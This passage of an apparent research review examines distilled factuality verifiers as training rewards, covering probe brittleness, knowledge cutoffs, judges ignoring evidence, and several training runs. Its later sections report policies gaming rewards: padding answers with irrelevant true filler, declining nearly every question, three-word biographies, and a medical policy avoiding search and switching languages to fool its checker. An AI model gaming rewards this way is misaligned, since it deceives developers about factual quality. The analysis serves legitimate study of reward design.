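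Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of wording, but a distilled verifier keeps the same weights while the policy's style changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a fixed probe, a direction in activations that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original TruthfulQA questions. On 106 reworded held-out questions, it ranked responses correctly only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Even replacing words with synonyms caused this drop, which suggests that the direction depended heavily on the original phrasing. But the study used language models fine-tuned to give wrong answers, so the size of the drop may not apply to a probe for ordinary factual errors.

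In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two seven-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. A student with a similar weakness could fail to use a stored fact just because the policy worded it unusually.

### Reward models and the style of particular language models

A scorer may also respond to how closely a text resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues computed the log-probability per byte that one language model assigned to a response, then subtracted the median of the values assigned by a panel of other models. The difference is high when the response is more typical of that model than of the others. Using ten language models, they compared this difference with the rewards that the same five reward models as before gave to 4,800 responses.

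The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Some familiar styles earned more reward and others less. Squaring the correlations suggests that style accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16 percent for individual models. These are correlations across different responses, so differences in quality could explain part of them.

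*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by having many reward models score the same responses. Each reward model starts from an existing language model, and on average it ranked that language model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern also held when the paper separated the reward models by training data.

A developer might try to avoid this by building the student from a different language model than the policy, but that could make the student less useful for training the policy. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, the reward models that started from a different line of models than the policy often helped it less, even when they scored well on the benchmark. Their experiment measured general performance on a range of tasks, so the result may be different when the reward is for factuality alone.

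### Deliberate errors and natural ones

Testing a fact-checker requires false statements, and the easiest way to get them is to ask a language model to make mistakes. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four responses to a question and must score the only accurate one highest, which guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time. Some of the inaccurate responses come from models answering normally, and others from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Malik and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the items because Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed about which response was most accurate.

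Malik and colleagues also built versions of the test with only natural errors, only deliberate errors, and both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, though the researchers don't report by how much. They suggest that reward models are good at detecting errors made on request.

There are several plausible reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. A model prompted to make a mistake has to depart from what it would normally write, and may produce an odd date or an unlikely name. A natural error is something the model was likely to write, so it tends to read like the correct statements around it. The reward model may also have learned the same falsehood from similar training data. Deliberate errors might also be larger.

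If the errors in a test looked unusual, a distilled verifier would seem better at judging a policy's output than it is. Changing the dates in true claims, for example, would mostly test whether the verifier notices unlikely dates. The Baidu team avoided this problem by taking its test claims from the answers of the models it planned to train. The claims therefore contained the models' own mistakes, although those mistakes could change during training.

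In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B on two preference collections. The best model trained on the Tülu collection chose the accurate response 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the best one trained on the Skywork collection. Both started with the same weights, so the 13-point gap must come from training. The Tülu collection was more than three times as large and used GPT-4o's judgements, so either its size or its content could explain the difference. Neither collection consisted of verdicts from a grounded verifier, but the result suggests that the choice of labels can greatly affect accuracy even when students start with the same stored knowledge.

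## Tests on events after the training cutoff

Claims about events after a model's training cutoff give a cleaner test than most, because the model can't have memorized the answer. If it does better than guessing on claims about the death toll of a recent bridge collapse, it must be using the text it is given or general knowledge of such accidents.

Developers usually give a single cutoff date, but a model may know something about later events, because later stages of training can include newer text and journalists write about elections and Olympic Games long before they take place. Most of the tests below use general-purpose models, which haven't learned from a grounded verifier's verdicts. A verifier distilled from one of them would start with the same gap in its knowledge and might rely on cues learned from older claims.

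### New events, changed facts and late discoveries

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on claims about eight events, including the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it had no record of the collapse, and its record of the bridge was presumably out of date. A new event can therefore also change an old fact. Elections often do this. The claim "Anne Hidalgo is mayor of Paris" was true for years and became false on 28 March 2026, when she left office.

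One of the study's true claims is that a loose wire contributed to the blackouts on the ship that hit the bridge. The wire was loose before the bridge fell, but investigators didn't announce its role until November 2025. The training data of a model with a cutoff in early 2025 could therefore include a good deal about the collapse but nothing about the wire. A test that sorted claims by the date of the event would wrongly count this claim as one the model could have learned. The test should instead use the date when text about the fact first appeared.

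An evidence-blind verifier can make two errors on such claims. It may reject a true claim that conflicts with its stored knowledge, for example when a policy correctly names Hidalgo's successor. It may also accept a false claim that sounds plausible, such as a wrong death toll for the bridge. Changed facts mostly lead to the first error, while new events and late discoveries make the second more likely. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, but they affect training differently, because the first penalises a policy for up-to-date answers and the second rewards it for made-up ones.

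### What conflict with stored knowledge can reveal

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of models that keep learning from a stream of claims, separates these cases in a controlled way. Some claims concern real facts the model already knew, while others concern invented people, about whom no model could have stored anything. The study scored each claim by how strongly it conflicted with what the model had stored.

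This score ranked false claims about known facts above true new claims 83 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It ranked false claims about the invented people above true ones only 49 percent of the time, and two models with twice as many parameters did no better. It ranked false claims about known facts above genuine changes to those facts only 53 percent of the time. A threshold that blocked 77 percent of these false claims also blocked 75 percent of the genuine changes. The score can detect that a claim contradicts what the model learned, but not whether the claim is wrong or the model is out of date.

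Two language models then judged the claims. For some claims, the judge also received a source, and the prompt stated that the source was correct. The table shows how often each judge accepted each kind of claim.

| Claim | phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| False claim about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
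| Genuine change to a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Genuine change to a known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |
| False claim about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without a source, the judges rejected nearly every new claim, and they avoided accepting plausible inventions only because they rejected true news too. A distilled verifier could easily do the opposite and accept most new claims. The Baidu team's training set had two supported claims for every refuted one, so a verifier trained on it, with no other information to use, would learn to score unfamiliar claims at about 0.67.

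When shown the source, the judges also rejected most of the changes that the study counted as genuine. The study created these changes by taking real facts and declaring a false value to be the new truth. A judge has better reason to doubt such a change than to doubt an election result, so the acceptance rates of 30 and 40 percent may be unusually low.

### How far general knowledge reaches

Stored knowledge can still help with claims about new events. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o generated 800 false claims about the study's eight events, and GPT-4o-mini, the model being tested, judged each claim and labelled the basis for its judgement. It labelled 398 judgements as having no reliable basis, 370 as decidable from general knowledge, 31 as based on the claim's resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory, and one as based on recall of specific facts.

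The share with no reliable basis varied from 17 to 63 percent by event. It was lowest for the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, which has attracted conspiracy theories for years. A model can reject a claim that the Forum implants microchips in people without any information about that meeting. But it needs specific information to judge many claims about the Baltimore bridge, the Paris Olympics or Iran's missile attack on Israel, and the share was at least 55 percent for each of those events.

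These figures are the model's self-reports, and no one checked them against its training data. Guo and colleagues also ran the check on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose January 2025 cutoff falls after most of the events. It reported no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims in the main experiment, close to GPT-4o-mini's 108. Guo and colleagues explain that the false claims had never circulated, so a model could have learned a lot about the event and still have nothing stored about the claim. The same is true of a detail that a policy has just made up, whatever the date of the event.

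General knowledge helps less when a model has to supply the new fact itself. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without search. The questions were about facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff among the models tested. Accepting or rejecting a claim is easier, since the claim already contains a candidate answer.

*RealFactBench* (2025) measured that easier task. GPT-4o correctly judged 70 percent of the benchmark's older claims, but only 49 percent of the claims from after the model's training cutoff. The two sets contain different claims, so part of the drop could come from the newer ones being harder. Even so, a developer who validated a verifier on older claims would greatly overestimate its accuracy on recent ones.

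### Writing style in place of missing facts

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues tested whether a judge that lacks the facts can rely on persuasive wording instead. They had collected 214,646 claims investigated by professional fact-checkers and classified the persuasion strategies in them, such as appeals to fear or authority. GPT-4o-mini, playing 50 American adults, then rated the believability of 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

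Without any briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. The gap was only 0.28 for false claims on which it had reported no factual basis. Prompting it to consider accuracy made no difference. Guo and colleagues then briefed the model on the common strategies and reminded it that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. The overall gap rose to 2.06. For the false claims on which the model had reported no factual basis, the gap rose to 1.66, and the model ranked a true claim above one of these 78 percent of the time, up from 60 percent.

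This is evidence that surface cues can help a judge that has no relevant facts. But GPT-4o wrote the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, and most of the true ones are dry statements of dates, names and numbers. The model may partly have been separating news summaries from machine-written persuasion. Some of the true claims also describe events from before the cutoff, including the claim that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set up Project 2025 in 2022.

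A policy's ordinary mistakes would contain fewer such clues. For example, an answer that gives the wrong ferry time in neutral prose doesn't appeal to fear. Some pipelines also rewrite answers as separate claims, which may remove persuasive wording.

The same knowledge can make a judge worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of strategies without the reminder, its gap on claims with no factual basis fell from 0.88 to 0.44 because it rated true claims lower. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. Among 749 human participants, the full briefing didn't significantly improve average judgement, but it widened the gap on unfamiliar topics by 0.42 points.

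In another test, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 events after being given varying amounts of information about persuasion strategies. Unbriefed judges rated the claims 2.68 on average when GPT-4o had no such information and 2.94 when it was told which strategies tend to occur together. All the claims were false, so the higher rating can't reflect more truth. Briefing the judge lowered the ratings by more than this increase, but GPT-4o received no feedback from the briefed judge. A policy in training gets a score for every answer and could learn to avoid whatever wording the judge penalised.

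### Judges that override the evidence

A developer might respond by giving the verifier current evidence, which can work very well. *CAAFC* (2026) reports that a fact-checker built on Llama 3.3 and given external evidence was 90.8 percent accurate on 196 claims published after the model's release, about the same as on older claims. But a verifier doesn't always follow the evidence it receives.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges that were instructed to grade answers against a supplied reference answer. The researchers replaced some references with wrong ones and wrote answers to match. The judges should have accepted these answers, even though they were false, because they agreed with the reference, but they often rejected them.

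On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent when the new reference was a random answer of the same general type, and from 99.1 to 77.1 percent when it was wrong but plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the random SciQ replacements, a version of Qwen3 without step-by-step reasoning dropped from 98.6 to 49.3 percent, while the reasoning version dropped from 99.0 to 85.2 percent. The severity of the problem therefore varied between judges, and size alone didn't remove it.

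Lee and colleagues traced the failure to the judge's stored knowledge. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because the judge had weaker stored knowledge of those answers. That is encouraging for recent news, but the name of a head of government can change and is also very well known.

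Prompting gave limited protection. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the random SciQ replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues tested models only on grading answers to questions, and they caution that the result may not hold for fact verification.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a study closer to fact-checking, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked seven models to judge real-world claims several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident when it gave the same verdict each time. Accurate evidence corrected confidently wrong verdicts in only 25 to 44 percent of cases. The researchers also assembled 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that models had judged false without evidence.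 They conclude that models accept missing or updated information more readily than they correct a confident error.

Newer models have this problem too. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), models had to answer questions using only a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. The study also had GPT-4o grade answers only on whether they agreed with a reference answer. When the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, the reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o marked an answer wrong that agreed with this but recommended motor oil as a remedy, as the supplied passage had.

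A grounded verifier may therefore base some verdicts on its memory even when it has retrieved the right page. If it rejects a correct report of a new mayor, a student distilled from it learns to reject the report too. An audit with the same verifier would not reveal the error, because the two models would agree.

### Whether a document is still in force

Judges can also defer too much to what they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which are numbered documents that the publisher sometimes replaces. The publisher's index records every replacement, so the researchers knew the right answers without labeling anything. Each question asked which document was the standard for a given topic on a given date, and the judge assessed an answer that cited one document.

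In 48 of these answers, the cited document had already been replaced. Each judge received the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new document, with any mention of the replacement removed. It could also receive a line from a record of which documents were still in force. When the record was correct, each judge caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

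| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" restored few of the catches they had lost. The warning helped three of the judges a great deal but also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record.

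Without the record, the judges seem to have relied partly on a surface cue, similar titles. Every document they wrongly flagged as replaced had almost the same title as the newer document. Shah and colleagues hesitate to call this a shortcut because similar titles are often good evidence of a replacement in this collection. The samples are small, and a second random choice of deletions changed the numbers somewhat, but every judge again did worse with the record.

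An old copy of an encyclopedia is incomplete in the same way, since it lists last year's mayor but not her successor. The Baidu team labelled its claims using a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025, which would presumably have supported the claim that Hidalgo was mayor of Paris. Training on that label would not teach a student model to lower the claim's score after she left office.

Some outdated assumptions never appear as claims. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked models with web search to recommend people for tasks when an obvious candidate had recently died or left office. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, and the obvious candidate, Tony Hoare, had died on 5 March 2026. At their higher effort setting, most of the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time when asked directly whether such people were still alive,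 but their accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower when asked for recommendations. In most configurations, over three quarters of the failures occurred because the model never searched to find out whether the person was still alive.

If a response recommends Hoare to write a foreword, the extraction step might pass a grounded verifier only claims about his career, all of them true. The verifier would mark every claim as supported, and a student trained on those verdicts would learn that the recommendation was sound. To avoid this, the extraction step would have to add the unstated claim that Hoare can still write a foreword.

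### How a frozen verifier ages

A distilled verifier's weights usually stay fixed while it provides rewards, so its knowledge gets older as training continues. Most of the gap between its knowledge and current events may already exist when training starts, since that can be months after the base model's cutoff. The gap grows with every later project that reuses the verifier.

Suppose a verifier has stored the names of the mayors of 1,000 cities. Each mayor serves a single four-year term, and the starting dates are spread evenly, so after a year 250 of the cities have a new mayor. The verifier gives 1 to each name it has stored and 0 to any other. A policy that always names the current mayor would score 0.75 on average, while a policy that repeats the old list would score 1, although a quarter of its answers are false. After two years, the up-to-date policy would score 0.50.

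A policy with the same cutoff as the verifier and no access to search would probably repeat the old list anyway. The verifier does more harm when the policy can search or comes from a newer base model. If two of eight answers to a question name the new mayor and the rest name the old one, Group Relative Policy Optimization makes the two correct answers less likely. Reusing an old verifier with a newer policy can therefore make the policy lose knowledge it already had.

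Retraining the verifier on new verdicts would update its base rates and the link it has learned between cues and truth to match the policy's current writing, but the only new facts it would learn are those in the newly labelled claims. Refuted claims would add little, because learning that Hidalgo is no longer mayor doesn't reveal who is. Old verdicts would also need to be dated or rechecked, or the training set would contain the same sentence labelled both "supported" and "not supported".

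Facts learned this way may also be fragile. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, a small model fine-tuned on new claims gave the right value for 71 to 79 percent of the true ones when asked in the original wording, but for only about 40 percent when the question was paraphrased. Versions that learned most of 100 changed facts also retained about five percentage points fewer of the unchanged facts. A developer could instead distil the verdicts into a newer base model. This would add far more knowledge of recent events than a set of labelled claims could, but only up to the new model's cutoff.

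Putting today's date in the prompt takes much less work. The verifier could then infer that its information about mayors is a year old and, if well calibrated, would lower its score for each stored name from 1 to 0.75. But the remaining 0.25 would be split among all possible successors. Without other clues in the text, the verifier would still score the old mayor above the correct new one in all 250 cities. The lower scores would be useful mainly if the system ran a search for uncertain claims.

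A date in the question helps more when the verifier also has dated documents to compare with it. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers that correctly cited an old standard because the question asked about a time before its replacement. When the judges had both documents and their dates, three of the four flagged none of these answers, and the fourth wrongly flagged three. The date in the question helped because the judges could compare it with the replacement's publication date. An evidence-blind verifier can do this only if it learned the date of the change in training, which it hasn't for a change after its cutoff.

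## Training runs that use a learned factuality score as the reward

A matched pair can show that a date or a citation raises a score, but not that a policy would learn to add one. Testing that requires training a policy on the score and then checking its answers against evidence. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this, and their policy made fewer false claims after training. Other teams have trained policies on rewards that still use the evidence, and some of those policies learned to score well without giving better answers.

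### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Researchers had already used probes to monitor models for false claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search label the names, dates and citations in other models' answers, then trained probes to flag the invented ones as a model writes. Prasad and colleagues used that project's question set and made probes the source of the reward.

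The grounded verifier was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. It extracted about 65 checkable details from each answer by Gemma 3 12B, the model to be improved, and checked each detail twice. If the two verdicts disagreed, the label became "insufficient information". Of nearly five million details, 65 percent were supported, 23 percent were unsupported, and the rest remained unsettled.

Suppose Gemma writes that Magna Carta stayed in force until King John's death. One probe marks where the claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is 0.7 or higher, the policy gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. The policy writes 32 replies. It might write in one that the Pope annulled the charter in August 1215, and in another that it isn't sure how long the charter remained in force.

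Two further probes score the replies, one for corrections and one for retractions. They were trained on about 628,000 replies that Gemini had graded using web search. They predict Gemini's grade from the activations of the original Gemma, whose weights stay frozen. The frozen Gemma also checks the text of each reply. An unreadable reply receives a reward of −0.2, and a vague one receives 0. For the same probe score, a retraction receives about two thirds of the reward for a correction, because retracting a claim is easier than finding the right fact.

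Even so, the policy learned to retract false claims, the easier skill, before it learned to correct them. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the monitor had caught, up from 13 percent, but it corrected only 2.6 percent, down from 4.2. The reward included a term that reduced the value of retractions when they exceeded 40 percent of the total, which probably helped corrections recover. By the end of training, at step 360, the policy corrected about 17 percent of these claims and correctly retracted 36 percent.

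### Where the 58 percent came from

In validation, the probe that estimates whether a claim is false had an AUC of 0.94, so it scored a false claim above a true one 94 percent of the time. In use, 85 percent of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56 percent of the false claims. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the probe got worse. But validation used claim boundaries marked by Gemini and activations from the original Gemma, while the system in use had to find the boundaries itself and worked from the trained policy's activations.

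False claims fell by 58 percent with this monitor running and the best of 32 replies inserted into each answer. The table gives the breakdown, averaged over three random seeds.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Fall, in percentage points of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy answering alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained policy with its corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
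| The same answers, counting resolved claims and damaged true ones | 7.4 | 13 |

The 35 points come from what the policy writes after a correction. A model that has just corrected itself mid-answer makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. It also makes fewer claims overall, 59.1 per answer compared with 63.6 for the original Gemma, so some of this gain may come from saying less. The policy answering alone made 63.4 claims, almost the same as before training, so saying less can't explain its 10-point gain.

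Much of the 58 percent reduction in false claims doesn't depend on training. When the original Gemma used the same monitor and inserted its own corrections, with one reply per flagged claim instead of the best of 32, false claims fell by about 31 percent. The trained policy, also with one reply per claim, cut them by just under 57 percent, so training on the probe scores added about 25 points. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded replies, without a reward, cut false claims by 39 percent in a single run but didn't reduce them in answers written without the monitor.

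### How far the result counts against the concern

Gemini found about four times as many correct corrections at the end of training as at the start. The number should not have risen if the reward, which is computed without the evidence, had taught the policy only to imitate surface cues. This run is therefore the best published evidence that a probe trained on a grounded verifier's labels can supply a useful reward.

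The choice of scorer seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues prompted Gemma to grade the replies and trained a policy on those grades, and the policy made more false claims than before. Repeating the run with the final method was too expensive, so they instead compared the scorers on 256 replies per claim from the untrained model. Choosing replies by probe score resolved 34 percent of the caught claims, compared with 22 percent for Gemma's own grades. Neither scorer was given evidence and both used the same Gemma weights, so the missing evidence can't explain the difference. The probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of grounded verdicts, and they may also have had better access to what Gemma stores.

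But the reward scored only the corrections and retractions, not the original answers, so the policy could gain nothing by adding dates or citations to those answers. Their 10-point improvement was a side effect. A distilled verifier that scores whole answers would put direct pressure on their style, and this run can't show how a policy would respond.

A probe can also judge a retraction largely from the text. If the monitor has flagged a false claim about Magna Carta, the probe mainly has to detect whether the reply retracts that claim. Judging a correction is harder because it requires some knowledge of when the charter lapsed. With the best of 32 replies inserted, the policy corrected 22 percent of the flagged claims, retracted 36 percent and mishandled the other 42 percent.

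A policy trained against a probe on its own activations might also learn to raise its reward by changing those activations without changing its claims. Here the probes read the activations of a frozen Gemma during training, so the policy could influence the reward only through the text it wrote. After training, the reward probes selected equally good replies whether they read the activations of the frozen Gemma or of the trained policy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to change its activations in a way that misled the probes.

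Training also lasted only 360 steps and penalized the policy for drifting from a reference model. The share of caught claims that the policy corrected was still rising at the end. The published curves plot Gemini's verdicts but not the probes' average score, so they don't show whether the score had begun to rise faster than factual accuracy.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes could learn to reward it, and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand, using their own web searches, which guards against gross errors. A second verifier that makes different errors would have been a stronger check.

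Training did make the policy worse at keeping true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The original Gemma kept them 29 to 43 percent of the time, but the trained policy almost never did, because the reward gave nothing for keeping a claim. A grader with web search could have recognised these false alarms and rewarded the policy for keeping the claims, but the probe-based reward treated every flagged claim as false. There was only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58 percent already counts each damaged claim as a new error.

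In about 3 percent of answers, a mistaken correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail about the government's raid. It then wrote that it wasn't familiar with any case of that name, but kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. The policy had never practised continuing an answer after a correction, and Prasad and colleagues think this caused the problem.

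The tests covered biography, medicine, law and citations. They weren't designed around events after Gemma's training cutoff.

Computing the rewards with the probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 steps. Having Gemini grade the 9.8 million replies instead would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, at $35 per thousand searches. Neither figure includes the cost of the labels used to train and validate the probes, which would have been roughly $58,000 if each labelling call cost one search fee. Including that cost reduces the saving for a single run from about ninetyfold to about sixfold, although later runs could reuse the probes.

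### Policies that exploit a grounded reward

Supplying the evidence doesn't prevent gaming. The policy that answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law had a reward based on web searches. Chen and colleagues later measured this problem by training policies on different versions of their reward. Each version included

S/(T + 1),

where T is the number of claims in the answer and S the number supported by the search results. Some versions added a bonus for detail, proportional to log(1 + S), or a bonus of 0.1 if a language model preferred the answer to the starting model's answer. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged the win rate.

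| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy rewarded for precision and detail had the most accurate answers and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50 percent, with precision less than two points lower than when rewarding precision alone.

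These policies became more truthful by the measure they were trained on, but their answers became less relevant. The policy rewarded for precision alone made 10.1 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22.1. The evaluation used the original VeriScore, with different models from the faster version used in training. A reward that ignores evidence has the same weakness, since it also scores claims without checking whether they answer the question, but a policy could exploit it by making false claims as well as irrelevant ones.

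### Filler, refusals and one-word answers

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt each method in its original setting, then used each one to train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. On the shared tests, no method clearly improved on the model without this training, apart from a gain of 0.017 in one score and an apparent improvement that was an artefact of one-word answers.

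The study shows how filler can earn a high factuality score. One policy, asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance.

This happens because irrelevant true claims can raise the score by more than the relevance bonus when few of an answer's claims are supported. Suppose an answer about an obscure person makes ten claims, four of them supported, and so scores 4/11, or 0.36. Adding ten true statements about the person's profession raises the score to 14/21, or 0.67, a much larger gain than the 0.1 relevance bonus. But if 14 of an answer's 20 claims are already supported, adding two true but irrelevant claims raises the score only from 0.67 to 0.70, which is less than the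 bonus it would lose. This may be why the bonus worked well on average in Chen and colleagues' experiments but failed for people the model knew nothing about.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their run shows that the reward favors filler more clearly than it shows that the policy learned to add it. They trained with Chen and colleagues' reward for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and the average reward barely moved. The resulting policy put irrelevant supported claims in 36 percent of its biographies. That was at the bottom of the range for methods that wrote full answers, 36 to 46 percent, even though this policy had the strongest incentive to add filler. Longer training might have changed that result.

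KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so it does better by declining whenever p is below 2/3. In four of the five reproduction runs, it ended up declining at least 96 percent of the time. The other run, which followed the paper's recipe most closely, with an initial fine-tuning stage and a lower learning rate, did not.

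KnowRL's released model shows that accuracy can rise even when a model answers fewer questions correctly. On 500 short factual questions, its accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, much as its developers had reported. But this measure excludes questions the model declined to answer. The share it declined rose from 10 to 93 percent, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

A third method, FAITH, produced answers of about three words when asked for a biography. The main cause was fine-tuning on short answers, which shrank the policy's biographies from 274 words to three before it received any reward. The reward comes from a learned model that accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, a rule that might seem to encourage brevity. FAITH's biographies also had the highest share of supported claims of any method, because answers that short leave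 little room for error.

Amatya and colleagues scored each method's answers with every method's reward, and the rewards often ranked the answers differently. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above those of the policy FLAME had trained. Chen and colleagues' reward scored its own policy's answers highest, but only because the others lacked the required formatting and received −1. A policy could therefore improve on one reward while scoring worse on another, even though all are meant to encourage factual answers.

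These are small experiments. Each method had one training run, which updated only a small set of weights added to the shared model, and several of the original components were unavailable. The measurements were also noisy. When two human annotators agreed on a claim, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of its "not supported" ones. Policies trained on such verdicts lose reward for many true claims, and a student distilled from those verdicts would learn to reject similar claims.

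### A checker that tests well and trains badly

Accuracy on a test set is the usual reason for trusting a verifier as a reward. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, found that it can be a poor guide. They trained a medical assistant that searches the literature before it answers, using four different checkers. Each checker compares the claims in an answer with the retrieved passages and labels them supported, contradicted or neutral. The reward is roughly

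b(1 + c),

where b measures how well the answer matches a reference and c is positive when most claims have support, negative when the passages contradict them, and zero when they are all neutral.

One checker used Meditron, a medical language model that had done well on balanced tests of the same task. The checker chose a label by comparing the probabilities Meditron gave each option. During training, it labeled more than 97 percent of the claims neutral, regardless of the passages. This made c almost zero for every answer, so the policy learned from b alone.

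A stronger checker, based on GPT-4o-mini, gave many supported verdicts, and the policy exploited this checker too. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the policy replied in 85 characters that this may not happen but that the patient should avoid eating them. The checker found one claim and accepted it, so the whole answer counted as supported. After the researchers countered very short answers, the policy began to avoid searching. After they countered that, it answered in languages other than English, which the checker's English-only prompt couldn't handle properly.

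The results from Ji and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that a checker with a moderate rate of supported verdicts trains a better model. The policy trained with a small classifier, which had a moderate rate, scored 0.600 for similarity to physicians' answers. The GPT-4o-mini checker led to 0.591, and the Meditron checker to 0.599, even though it contributed almost nothing to the reward. The more convincing result is that a checker's accuracy on prepared examples did not predict how it would behave on a policy's own answers.

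A distilled verifier could fail much like the Meditron checker. It may give nearly the same score to every claim on a subject outside its stored knowledge. Group Relative Policy Optimization would then magnify any small score differences caused by wording.

### The missing experiment

None of these runs isolates the effect of removing the evidence. Li and colleagues at Baidu rewarded their policy with scores from a student that received only the claims, and Chen and colleagues rewarded theirs with verdicts based on searches. However, the two teams used different teachers, questions and starting models. Prasad and colleagues used probes that had no access to the evidence, but could not afford a matching run with Gemini's verdicts as the reward.

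A direct test would use one grounded verifier as the teacher and one set of labelled answers. Three students would start from the same weights and train on the same verdicts. The first would receive each answer with its retrieved pages, and the second would receive only the answer. The third would receive each answer with pages retrieved for a different one, like the wrong documents in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, to show whether extra text alone makes a difference. Four copies of one policy would then train, one on each student's scores and one on the teacher's verdicts.

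At regular points in training, the teacher and a second, independent verifier would check a sample of each policy's answers. These checks would be used to look for a gap between a student's average score and the share of true claims, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. If that gap grew for the student without evidence but not for the student with the right pages, the missing evidence would be the cause. If it grew equally for both, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the teacher's mistakes or the way the reward combines claims. The second verifier would help distinguish between those two causes, since it wouldn't make all of the teacher's mistakes.

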